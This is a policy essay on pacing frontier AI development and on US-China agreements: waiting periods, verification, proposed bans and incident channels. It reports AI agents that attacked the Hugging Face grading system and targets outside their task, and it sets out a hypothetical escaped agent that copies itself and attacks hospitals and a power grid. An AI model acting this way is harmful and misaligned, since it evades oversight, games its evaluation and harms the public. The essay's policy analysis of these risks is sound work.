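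He gives two reasons for his change of view. First, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

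He also thinks extra time has become more useful. When people first called for a pause in 2023, he could not see what researchers would do with it, because the models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He likens studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from.

These are good reasons to want a slowdown, but his objection in January was that one would not work. Neither faster progress nor a rogue swarm at OpenAI makes China more likely to stop. He answers that objection with the rule that democracies should slow down only by the size of their lead, which is much less than what most people mean by a global slowdown. He has therefore changed his mind about how dangerous the current pace is, but his view of China has changed little.

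Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country could be ahead in solving mathematics problems and behind in factories, drones or cyber defence, and Amodei does not explain which advantage would let China dominate the democracies. Bauschard also accuses him of treating AI as uncontrollable when he discusses safety and as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. The second charge is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks too, and that they would be a military threat if they avoided those risks.

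### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A six-month lead does not allow that much extra time. The United States could stop for six months or work at half speed for a year, but either would delay American AI by only six months before China caught up.

China might slow down as well, though, without agreeing to anything. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this argument for starting at home. If American companies had less capable models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the two countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, and that a share *k* of China's speed depends on American progress. A lead of *L* months then allows a total American delay of

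delay = L / (1 − k)

With a lead of six months, this gives:

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Delay before China catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 25% | 8 months |
| 50% | 12 months |
| 75% | 24 months |

Getting even one of Amodei's two years would require half of China's progress to depend on America's. Nobody has measured the share, though Z.AI's trouble with distillation suggests that it is well above zero. Tighter export controls could lengthen America's lead and allow more time, but theft could erase most of that lead.

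Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers this time without sacrificing the American lead. That is true only if China slows down as much as America does. If only the democracies slow down, the lead shrinks.

### Waiting periods

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is more specific. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He reports that evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic and that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He now wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally.

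The speed limit is the most concrete of these. Once a laboratory had a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Delaying the model's release would not by itself prevent such use.

Amodei prefers a waiting period to a simple ban because self-improvement is a matter of degree. Labs have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, and this worries nobody. At the other extreme, AI would improve itself with no human involved or able to follow what was happening. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it.

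In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland estimated how much time such rules would gain. He works at the AI Futures Project, which models how automated research might speed up AI. He considered two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
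|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The figures are highly uncertain medians, and they are based on the generous assumption that laboratories apply the wait to every small improvement. The later milestone moves further, probably because using a three-month-old model is a bigger handicap when AI is improving quickly. Anthropic has promised to try the 14-day version as an experiment.

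Lifland's model also suggests that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while the rest of a laboratory's research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks this may be a slight underestimate. Even so, it is a reason not to treat postponed training runs as proof of restraint.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks Amodei badly underestimates how long safety will take. He believes that learning to align superintelligence with high confidence would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would also rather cap the compute that laboratories spend on AI research than block models that become too capable for their safeguards. A compute cap is easier to check because officials can count chips, while experts dispute how to judge whether a safeguard is good enough because the science is immature.

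Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is also sceptical. He thinks Amodei merely asserts that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States should slow China by other means, including three export control bills before Congress. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

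### Deals without trust

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to hold despite their existing suspicion of each other. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues predicted little agreement in *AI Safety* (2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis before Trump and Xi met in September. The two leaders did set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but such a channel does not by itself slow AI development.

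In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) doesn't think trust is necessary. She ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards in that field. She expects the two governments to keep disagreeing about surveillance, censorship, military use and the values AI should serve, but thinks they could still agree on preventing catastrophe, since neither gains from AI that copies itself, escapes oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon.

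She would have Washington and Beijing agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development work must slow or stop when they appear, rather than negotiate a limit on the speed of AI development. Her examples include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual jumps in the use of chips, and methods that leave humans less able to see what a system is doing. These restrictions have to take effect before the dangerous ability arrives, because afterwards may be too late.

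Governments may more readily accept an agreement to slow down only if warning signs appear than an immediate slowdown, because those that doubt the danger can sign and expect never to have to act. The difficulty is establishing that a warning sign has appeared. An outsider might notice a jump in chip use, but only people inside a laboratory can see how much of its research AI is doing or whether a model has been trying to deceive its evaluators. As Wagman acknowledges, placing evaluators in each company doesn't solve this problem between rival states, since Beijing has no reason to believe an evaluator whom Washington trusts.

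Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Her aim is to make cheating detectable enough and costly enough that it doesn't pay. If cheating is worth *G* to a government that gets away with it, and costs *P* to one that doesn't, the chance of detection has to be higher than

G / (G + P)

If a country gains 30 by cheating and loses 60 if caught, inspectors need to catch cheating one time in three to deter it. If the gain rises to 240 and the penalty stays the same, they need to catch it four times in five. An agreement of this kind is therefore hardest to enforce on anyone who believes the dominance doctrine, because they expect an almost unlimited gain from cheating.

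The Financial Action Task Force is a partly encouraging precedent. Its members inspect one another's defences against money laundering and publish lists of countries that fall short, and banks then treat those countries with suspicion. But the listed countries have mostly been smaller economies, and it is much harder to penalise the United States or China for cheating.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein assume that Beijing will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling", meaning restrictions that would hold China's AI back, and use the threat to get a deal that binds both countries. Beijing would then have to weigh joint pacing against remaining free of limits but having far fewer resources to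 develop AI.

An appeal to shared danger cannot persuade a Chinese government that worries little about losing control of AI, but the threat might, because that government might still prefer joint pacing to a severe shortage of compute. The threat also lets America bargain with export controls, whereas Amodei wants them in force whatever China does. If Washington already withholds everything it can, it has nothing left to threaten, and if it won't relax any controls in return for an agreement, Beijing has no reason to sign one.

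Salib's plan has weaknesses too. It works only if Beijing believes the threat, but American policy keeps changing. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes Washington as choosing between making deals over its technology controls and enforcing them robustly, and expects something in between. Trump has already approved sales of one good Nvidia chip. The threat will also lose force as China makes more of its own chips. A threat to cripple China's AI also resembles the containment Beijing already complains about, so it could persuade Chinese leaders to hurry instead.

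### Second place for ever

Chinese distrust of a slowdown extends beyond officials. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that spread widely in September. Liu expects AI to match him within a year at his speciality, writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. He would mourn that, but he sees no point in slacking off, because other companies' models would end his career anyway.

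Liu thinks everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. His reasoning closely resembles the American case for racing, which is that somebody will build the technology anyway and it should not be the other side. Liu is one engineer with no say in Chinese policy, but an agreement that froze today's order would still have to overcome this distrust among Chinese engineers as well as officials.

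Negotiators could avoid freezing the order in several ways. They could set the same capability ceiling for both countries, so that the leader stops first and the follower catches up. Beijing would like this, but Americans who regard the lead as protection would not. A rule that slowed both countries by the same proportion would preserve the American lead, so those Americans would favor it and Beijing would object. Both sides could also accept a ceiling with some compensation for the leader, such as stricter inspection in China while it catches up. None of these terms satisfies both Amodei's wish to keep the lead and Salib's condition that China must not be second forever, because the two demands contradict each other in any lasting agreement.

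### What inspectors would have to see

Verifying a nuclear treaty mostly means counting large metal objects, but an agreement on AI would also limit what people do with ordinary-looking computers. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely 2026), an explainer posted that October by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, surveys methods that one country can use alone, such as satellites, and methods that need the other's cooperation, such as on-site inspectors.

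| What to check | How to check it | Where the check is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Compare factory and sales records with counts in data centres | Smuggled chips, and chips that companies bought before the counting began |
| Data centres | Look for buildings, power lines and cooling units in satellite images | Images show how much a site could compute, but not what it is computing |
| Large training runs | Read records from the chips and repeat a small part of the training to see if the results match | A developer could spread a run over several sites or disguise it as service to customers |
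| AI doing AI research | Put people inside the laboratories, with access to records and staff | It looks like ordinary programming, and the visitors might learn valuable secrets |

Chips are the best place to start verifying a treaty. Few companies can make advanced ones, and a frontier model needs a great many. Epoch AI's study of Horinger shows how much an outsider can already work out from satellite images, but the top of its estimate was about four times the bottom, far too wide a range for a treaty. Inspectors with permission to enter could count the chips directly.

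Inspectors would not need to find every chip. Suppose, hypothetically, that training a frontier model takes three months on 100,000 chips. A government that had hidden 10,000 chips would need two and a half years to do the same work, and inspectors might find the chips in that time. But training methods improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, a government that started a year later could train the model in ten months, and one that started two years later would need little more than three. Inspections that are good enough when an agreement begins may therefore not stay good enough.

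Training runs are harder to monitor. The chips that train a model can also run it for customers, so an agreement that let people keep using AI would leave huge numbers of them switched on. Inspectors could look at the connections between machines, because training usually needs many chips to exchange a lot of data. This check becomes less reliable as developers learn to train across distant sites, or to improve finished models with work that looks more like everyday use.

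AI research by AI is probably the weakest point, and it is what Amodei, Lifland and Wagman most want to control. A waiting period forbids a company to use its best model for a particular purpose. To check compliance, somebody has to see who gave the model which task. American evaluators may be able to do this at Anthropic, with the company's help. It is hard to imagine the Chinese government letting people Washington trusts read DeepSeek's internal records, or the American government allowing the reverse.

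Singer says the science of verification is at an early stage and it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. He still considers it worth funding, because companies also need a way to show each other that they are keeping their promises. That is a good argument for starting with American companies. If four of these rivals worked out how to prove their restraint to one another, they would have built most of the equipment needed for an agreement with China, and they could make their mistakes where the stakes are lower.

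### Bans in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, would go much further than Amodei. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Newsweek reported that in early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and again asked for a pause and a ban.

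The public is more sympathetic to slowing AI down than Congress is. josefely cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. However, people who want AI to slow down do not necessarily want to ban it, and the question about speed did not mention China.

One objection, made in a Reason headline, is that the bill would make some current AI illegal. A ban on superintelligence alone would come too late if nobody recognised the dangerous system until it existed, so the bill also has to cover precursors. But those precursors are useful products that hundreds of millions of people already have. A wider definition would make the ban safer but less likely to pass. Trump's decision to call all AI "super intelligence" is likely to complicate the drafting.

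The other objection is that an American law would stop only American companies, so if a ban outlasted their lead, China would move ahead unless it accepted a ban too. Supporters can reply that a Chinese superintelligence is no more controllable than an American one, and that a country that has stopped can ask others to stop without hypocrisy, but neither reply gives Beijing a reason to comply.

Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Such a ban is closer to what worries the laboratories, and it would leave companies free to sell and improve AI in other ways. Amodei points out that AI already does some of the work of building AI, so Congress would have to decide how much to allow. A long waiting period is one way to set that limit, so Casar's and Amodei's positions may be closer than the words "ban"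 and "pacing" suggest. Trump would still have to sign whatever Congress passed.

### International control

Some researchers have drafted global treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a full example agreement with commentary. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks chips to enforce the limits, and forbids research that leads towards superintelligence. The prohibition would last until the world knew how to build superintelligence safely.

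Its proponents acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer, but they think racing is worse. Anyone who shares their estimate of the danger will probably agree, but a government that thinks the danger is small would be giving up its best strategic advantage for little benefit.

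Efficiency gains are the main technical problem for any treaty that limits compute, because a cap works only while capable models need a lot of compute. If better methods reduced the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, negotiators would have to lower the cap at the same rate to keep its effect. After three years the cap would be one twenty-seventh of the original, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips. At some point the cap would also restrict universities and ordinary businesses.

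This is why the draft agreement restricts research too. If nobody may look for better methods, the cap stays effective for longer. But research can take just a few people with an idea and a modest number of chips, so a government can hide it far more easily than a data centre. A ban on publishing would at least slow the spread of ideas, but it would also make it harder to tell honest researchers from those in a secret programme, since both would have stopped publishing.

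*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes an international effort to pace frontier AI development as part of a wider set of policies. In the scenario, governments coordinate with one another before they regulate seriously at home. The AI Futures Project has since said that the reverse order may be better in reality, with international rules growing out of domestic ones.

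Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince Beijing it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to reach superintelligence regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, and do what it could to slow China down.

Lifland would start with a US pause, whereas Salib would start with a threat. Pausing would be good evidence that Washington was sincere, because no government that was secretly racing would choose to give up ground. But the pause would use up the US lead during the negotiations. Chinese diplomats could see that every month of talks improved their position, which would give them a reason to take their time. Publishing an end date for the pause would weaken that incentive.

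William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-wrote the estimate that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade, has proposed an international convention to govern that period. It could cover the many new weapons and technologies that might arrive together, which a treaty on training runs would miss. The difficulty is negotiating it in time. The first strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972, and covered a few types of missile. If automated research made AI progress ten times as fast, talks of that length would span 25 years of progress at today's pace. Governments would have to settle most of the terms beforehand or stop development during the talks.

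Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, argues against global AI governance in general, not just particular treaties. Even if inspectors could count chips perfectly, a global institution governing AI would need some shared idea of what AI is for. Wagman herself does not expect Washington and Beijing to agree soon on censorship, surveillance or military use. Giving such an institution real power would give China a say over American technology, while a powerless one would mean accepting limits that only law-abiding countries observe.

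This counts heavily against a permanent world authority for AI, but much less against a pact to slow down at agreed warning signs, which requires only that the two governments share a fear. Opponents of global governance also have to say what they would do if the laboratories are right about self-improvement and a six-month lead is too short to make it safe. Staying ahead is a response to Chinese power, but it doesn't provide the extra years that making self-improvement safe would then require.

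### A pause in one field

In early December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their AI research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to The New York Times. Both labs had discovered that unreleased models could find weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, and had told the government.

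In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, name any algorithms or describe an immediate threat to the public.

The request is far narrower than a treaty. It covers one subject and two companies, and doesn't include China. But it shows that officials who reject a general slowdown will ask for a limited one when they see a specific danger, even though Chinese researchers can still look for the same weaknesses. Within days, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made the standard objection to one-sided restraint. She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country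 or a few laboratories.

The NSA has an unusually good reason to take the risk. Attackers can use a published weakness at once, while defenders need years to replace the codes in millions of machines, so even a short delay helps. Most AI research offers no such clear gain from a few quiet months, so the NSA's approach is a poor model for restraint across the whole field. It may be a better model for narrow subjects where a discovery is far easier to use than to defend against, such as the design of dangerous viruses.

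## Limited agreements with Beijing

Under the least demanding alternative to an unrestrained race, the United States and China would keep competing to build better AI at whatever speed they chose, but would agree on ways to keep an accident or a misunderstanding from becoming a war. Such agreements are much easier to reach than a joint slowdown because neither country would have to give up a lead or accept second place. The two governments made several of them in 2026, at summits in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen.

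### Hotlines and treaties

Diplomats call such modest steps confidence-building measures. CNAS (2021) defined them as actions that states take, alone or with others, to build trust and prevent unintended war. Most involve sharing information, giving notice or letting others observe.

The best-known limited agreement from the Cold War is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Letters between the two leaders took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, so in 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. The agreement removed no missiles, but it gave the leaders a faster way to explain military movements. President Johnson used the link in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship during the Six-Day War, to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft flying towards the scene were only going to investigate.

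Arms control limits weapons or how armies may use them. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their bases to check.

Arms control needs verification, but a confidence-building measure such as a hotline can be useful without it. The difference between the two matters most when one side cheats. A government that secretly keeps banned missiles may end up stronger than the rival that destroyed its own. If a government sends a false message over a hotline, its rival will trust the next message less but has lost no weapons.

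### Two precedents from 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Washington sent leading technical experts, who set out the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats, who complained about American export controls on AI chips.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes the year of diplomacy behind this statement as "grinding". It took that long even though the statement required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make the decision.

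The Lima statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures to check that a person is in charge. It also covers only the final decision, so a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning could still rely on AI to judge whether the warning is real.

### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no date or agenda. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind in Beijing and expected future meetings to limit risks without settling the main conflicts.

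In September, on the weekend before Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presented the AI discussion as part of a round of trade consultations.

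Both governments published the results of the Washington summit, and on AI the two versions nearly match. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists, as the seventh of eight items, an "AI Dialogue" with the same purpose and a channel for "AI incidents". The next exchange is due "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

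The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese list uses only "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for any AI, so the dialogue is not necessarily about machines smarter than people.

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent sounded more ambitious in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and that the channel would let them alert each other directly to serious incidents.

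Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase does not appear in the Chinese account of the meeting or in the remarks by Bessent that Reuters reported the next day, so it is unclear what the guardrails are or whether they add anything to the September agreements. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. He had said much the same at the White House.

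Bessent was more specific on his return, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, also quotes him as saying later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

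Bessent's two versions describe different rules. Some warships already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. The first version would seem to forbid that, while the second would allow it. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves every target or one who approves a campaign in the morning and lets software pick the targets all day. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions.

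| Result | What is in writing | What rests on spoken or press accounts | What anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Both governments' lists from September | Bessent's plan to share testing methods | Whether officials meet, but not whether they share anything useful |
| Incident channel | Both governments' lists from September | Bessent's promise of direct alerts about serious incidents | Whether somebody answers, but not what the other side leaves out |
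| "Minimum guardrails" | Nothing in the Chinese account | The phrase itself, from BigGo Finance | Nothing until somebody defines them |
| Human involvement in major military action | Xi's general call for human control of AI | The whole military understanding, from Bessent | Almost nothing, because software settings are invisible from outside |

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due on the 17th. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. But neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the Reuters report mentions a separate meeting of experts, who would have to compare tests.

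Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and mentions no plans for AI.

### Lonergan's yardstick

The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) assessed the September agreements in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, an article for the national security publication War on the Rocks. She points out that the agreements would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and that they include no means of verification or enforcement, so they are not arms control. She would judge them as confidence-building measures, by whether they make each country more transparent to the other and lower the risk of accidental escalation.

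Lonergan thinks both governments see a trade-off. Neither wants to fall behind in AI that could improve intelligence, targeting and command, but both worry about how it could affect decisions on nuclear weapons. As early as 2021, an official Chinese paper on military AI warned of strategic miscalculation and escalating conflicts.

She adds that Beijing also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule. This could cause trouble for the incident channel, because the two governments have not published a definition of an incident. Chinese officials might want to report or complain about an American model that spreads forbidden political material in China, while American officials would call that free speech.

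By Lonergan's standard, the September agreements are reasonable first steps, and it would be unfair to criticize them for not slowing AI down. The Shenzhen understanding, reached two weeks after her article, is harder to classify because a rule about how armies may use AI would be a form of arms control, but this one has no agreed public text and no inspectors.

### Limits before the weapons exist

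Some arms control specialists want to go further and act sooner. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in the Arms Control Association's magazine *Arms Control Today* in July 2026, presents a new initiative. Its organisers want governments, AI companies, security experts and scholars who study threats to human survival to shape the technology together before today's choices limit later options.

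Cold War history offers some support for agreeing on limits before a weapon is deployed. In 1970, while American and Soviet negotiators were discussing limits on missiles, the United States began deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviet Union followed, and both countries ended up with thousands of extra warheads that they were reluctant to give up. By contrast, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had stationed one there, so neither military had to give up orbital weapons and no factory depended on making them.

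In the Lima statement on nuclear decisions, both presidents likewise ruled out something that neither country was known to be doing. A similar agreement might rule out AI that attacks nuclear command systems without human instruction.

Early limits, however, depend on forecasts that may be wrong. In 2019 Pascal and Hwang expected AI to make existing weapons only somewhat better, and negotiators who relied on that forecast would probably have ignored autonomous hacking. It is also too late for early limits on much of the technology, because armed forces already use AI in war and companies have invested vast sums in agents that write and run code. Early limits are therefore most promising for narrow uses that nobody yet depends on.

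### Too weak to matter?

Many critics would say that the 2026 agreements are too small to make a difference. An incident channel does not make a laboratory test its models more carefully, and a dialogue does not stop recursive self-improvement. CNAS (2024) found that successful confidence-building measures have been rare. It saw promise in verifiable ones that build on existing rules for ships and aircraft, but AI has no comparable body of rules.

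The presidents also left the hardest subject, slowing AI development, out of their agreements. Most of the people who asked for a slower pace in September 2026 were worried about losing control of AI, and nothing in the agreements would delay a dangerous system.

Defenders reply that these agreements are possible because their goals are modest. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the United States can benefit from safety cooperation without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain an AI-enabled cyberattack before it spreads through shared software and supply chains. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in Washington either, but thought the new working groups could stop disputes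 from escalating.

Brookings distinguishes measures that make a military crisis involving AI less likely, such as prohibiting certain uses, from measures that limit the damage once a crisis has begun. The incident channel is of the second kind, so it would be worth having even if it never prevented an accident, but preventive measures would still be needed.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks that China and the United States must get beyond the security dilemma before any confidence-building measure can work. That order may be wrong. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when they trusted each other very little. But the crisis had badly frightened both governments, and nothing comparable has yet happened with AI.

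In the meantime, unofficial talks could do some of the groundwork. Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) reports that American and Chinese experts have kept meeting quietly to discuss loss of control over AI, cyber threats and the meaning of basic terms. An agreed definition of "incident" would be a useful result.

### Cover and leverage

Other critics worry that China could use the talks to appear responsible while it catches up, or could ask for better chips in return for its cooperation.

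The sceptics' best evidence comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, which reports that Chinese officials and companies have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI, and that Chinese diplomats used the Geneva talks to attack those controls. It also describes China's record of keeping arms control commitments as poor. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He did not mention chips in that passage, but it can easily be read as referring to them.

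Chinese commentators have also used the talks as propaganda. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that they were presenting the American request for talks as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead.

Beijing has broken off contact to punish Washington before. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If Beijing also stopped answering the incident channel during a dispute, the channel could be useless in the situations it is meant for.

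So far, however, there is little sign that Washington has given anything up for the AI agreements. None of the eight results of the September summit relaxes chip controls. In November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and Xi still called for closer communication on AI safety. That is only one case, and Xi also had tariffs to consider. Bessent and He also handle the trade negotiations, so they could easily exchange a concession on one subject for one on the other.

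A president who doesn't want to regulate American AI labs can also point to the talks with China when asked what he is doing about the dangers of AI.

### An agent that attacks both countries

A hypothetical accident illustrates the uses and limits of the incident channel. Suppose a laboratory in California is testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes. It copies itself to rented servers in several countries, then breaks into hospitals in Ohio and a power company in Guangdong, though no government ordered the attack.

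Washington can use the channel only after it learns of an escape, so the channel depends on a domestic rule that makes laboratories report escapes to the government within hours. OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests. If the agent in California started on one server and doubled its copies every three hours, there would be 256 copies after one day and more than 65,000 after two. By the time the laboratory understood what had happened, engineers in Guangdong might already have traced the attack to an American model.

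American officials would next have to decide whether to report it. The public terms of the agreement do not define which incidents qualify, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Zhang and Du note that whoever discloses a failure suffers the consequences and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. Lawyers at the laboratory would worry about lawsuits. Pentagon officials might not want to tell Beijing how an American model had got into a Chinese power company, because they might want to use the same method later.

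If the warning did go out, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also claim that its AI had escaped its control. Their decision would therefore depend on what the message contained. Suppose that they initially think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They expect an honest government to send a denial 80% of the time, and an attacker to send one 60% of the time. A bare denial would then lower their estimate of the chance that the incident was deliberate only from 50% to 43%.

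Suppose the American message includes the addresses of the servers and a way to shut the agent down. An attacker would rarely give away the means to stop its own attack. If Chinese officials think an attacker would do so 10% of the time and an honest government 80%, their estimate of the probability that the US is attacking falls to 11%. The damage in Ohio would also help convince them.

A warning would not stop the agent, even if Beijing believed it. Many of the agent's copies would be on servers in countries outside the agreement, so both governments would need help from local police and hosting companies. The channel could, however, keep Chinese commanders from retaliating while engineers worked on the problem. That benefit is narrow, but it could be enormous if the power failure happened during a confrontation over Taiwan.

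The case becomes harder if the agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory. Bessent already describes Chinese models as "dangerous" and cites their use in cyberattacks as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead. A Chinese official who reported an accident would give Washington another argument for tighter controls and might also get into trouble at home. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by partly protecting pilots who promptly report their own mistakes. Washington and Beijing could likewise promise not to impose sanctions over an accident that the other side reported quickly and honestly.

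## Competing with China without a sprint

Incident channels and dialogues leave both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like. Another group of critics would have the United States keep competing with China but stop treating the first superintelligence as the goal. The United States could make this change without Beijing's agreement.

### Five contests

In *The Real AI Race*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre made the fullest case for competing with China without a sprint. In their own summary of the essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they write that the United States is in at least five contests with China. They think it leads narrowly in the contest over frontier models and is in a weaker position in the rest.

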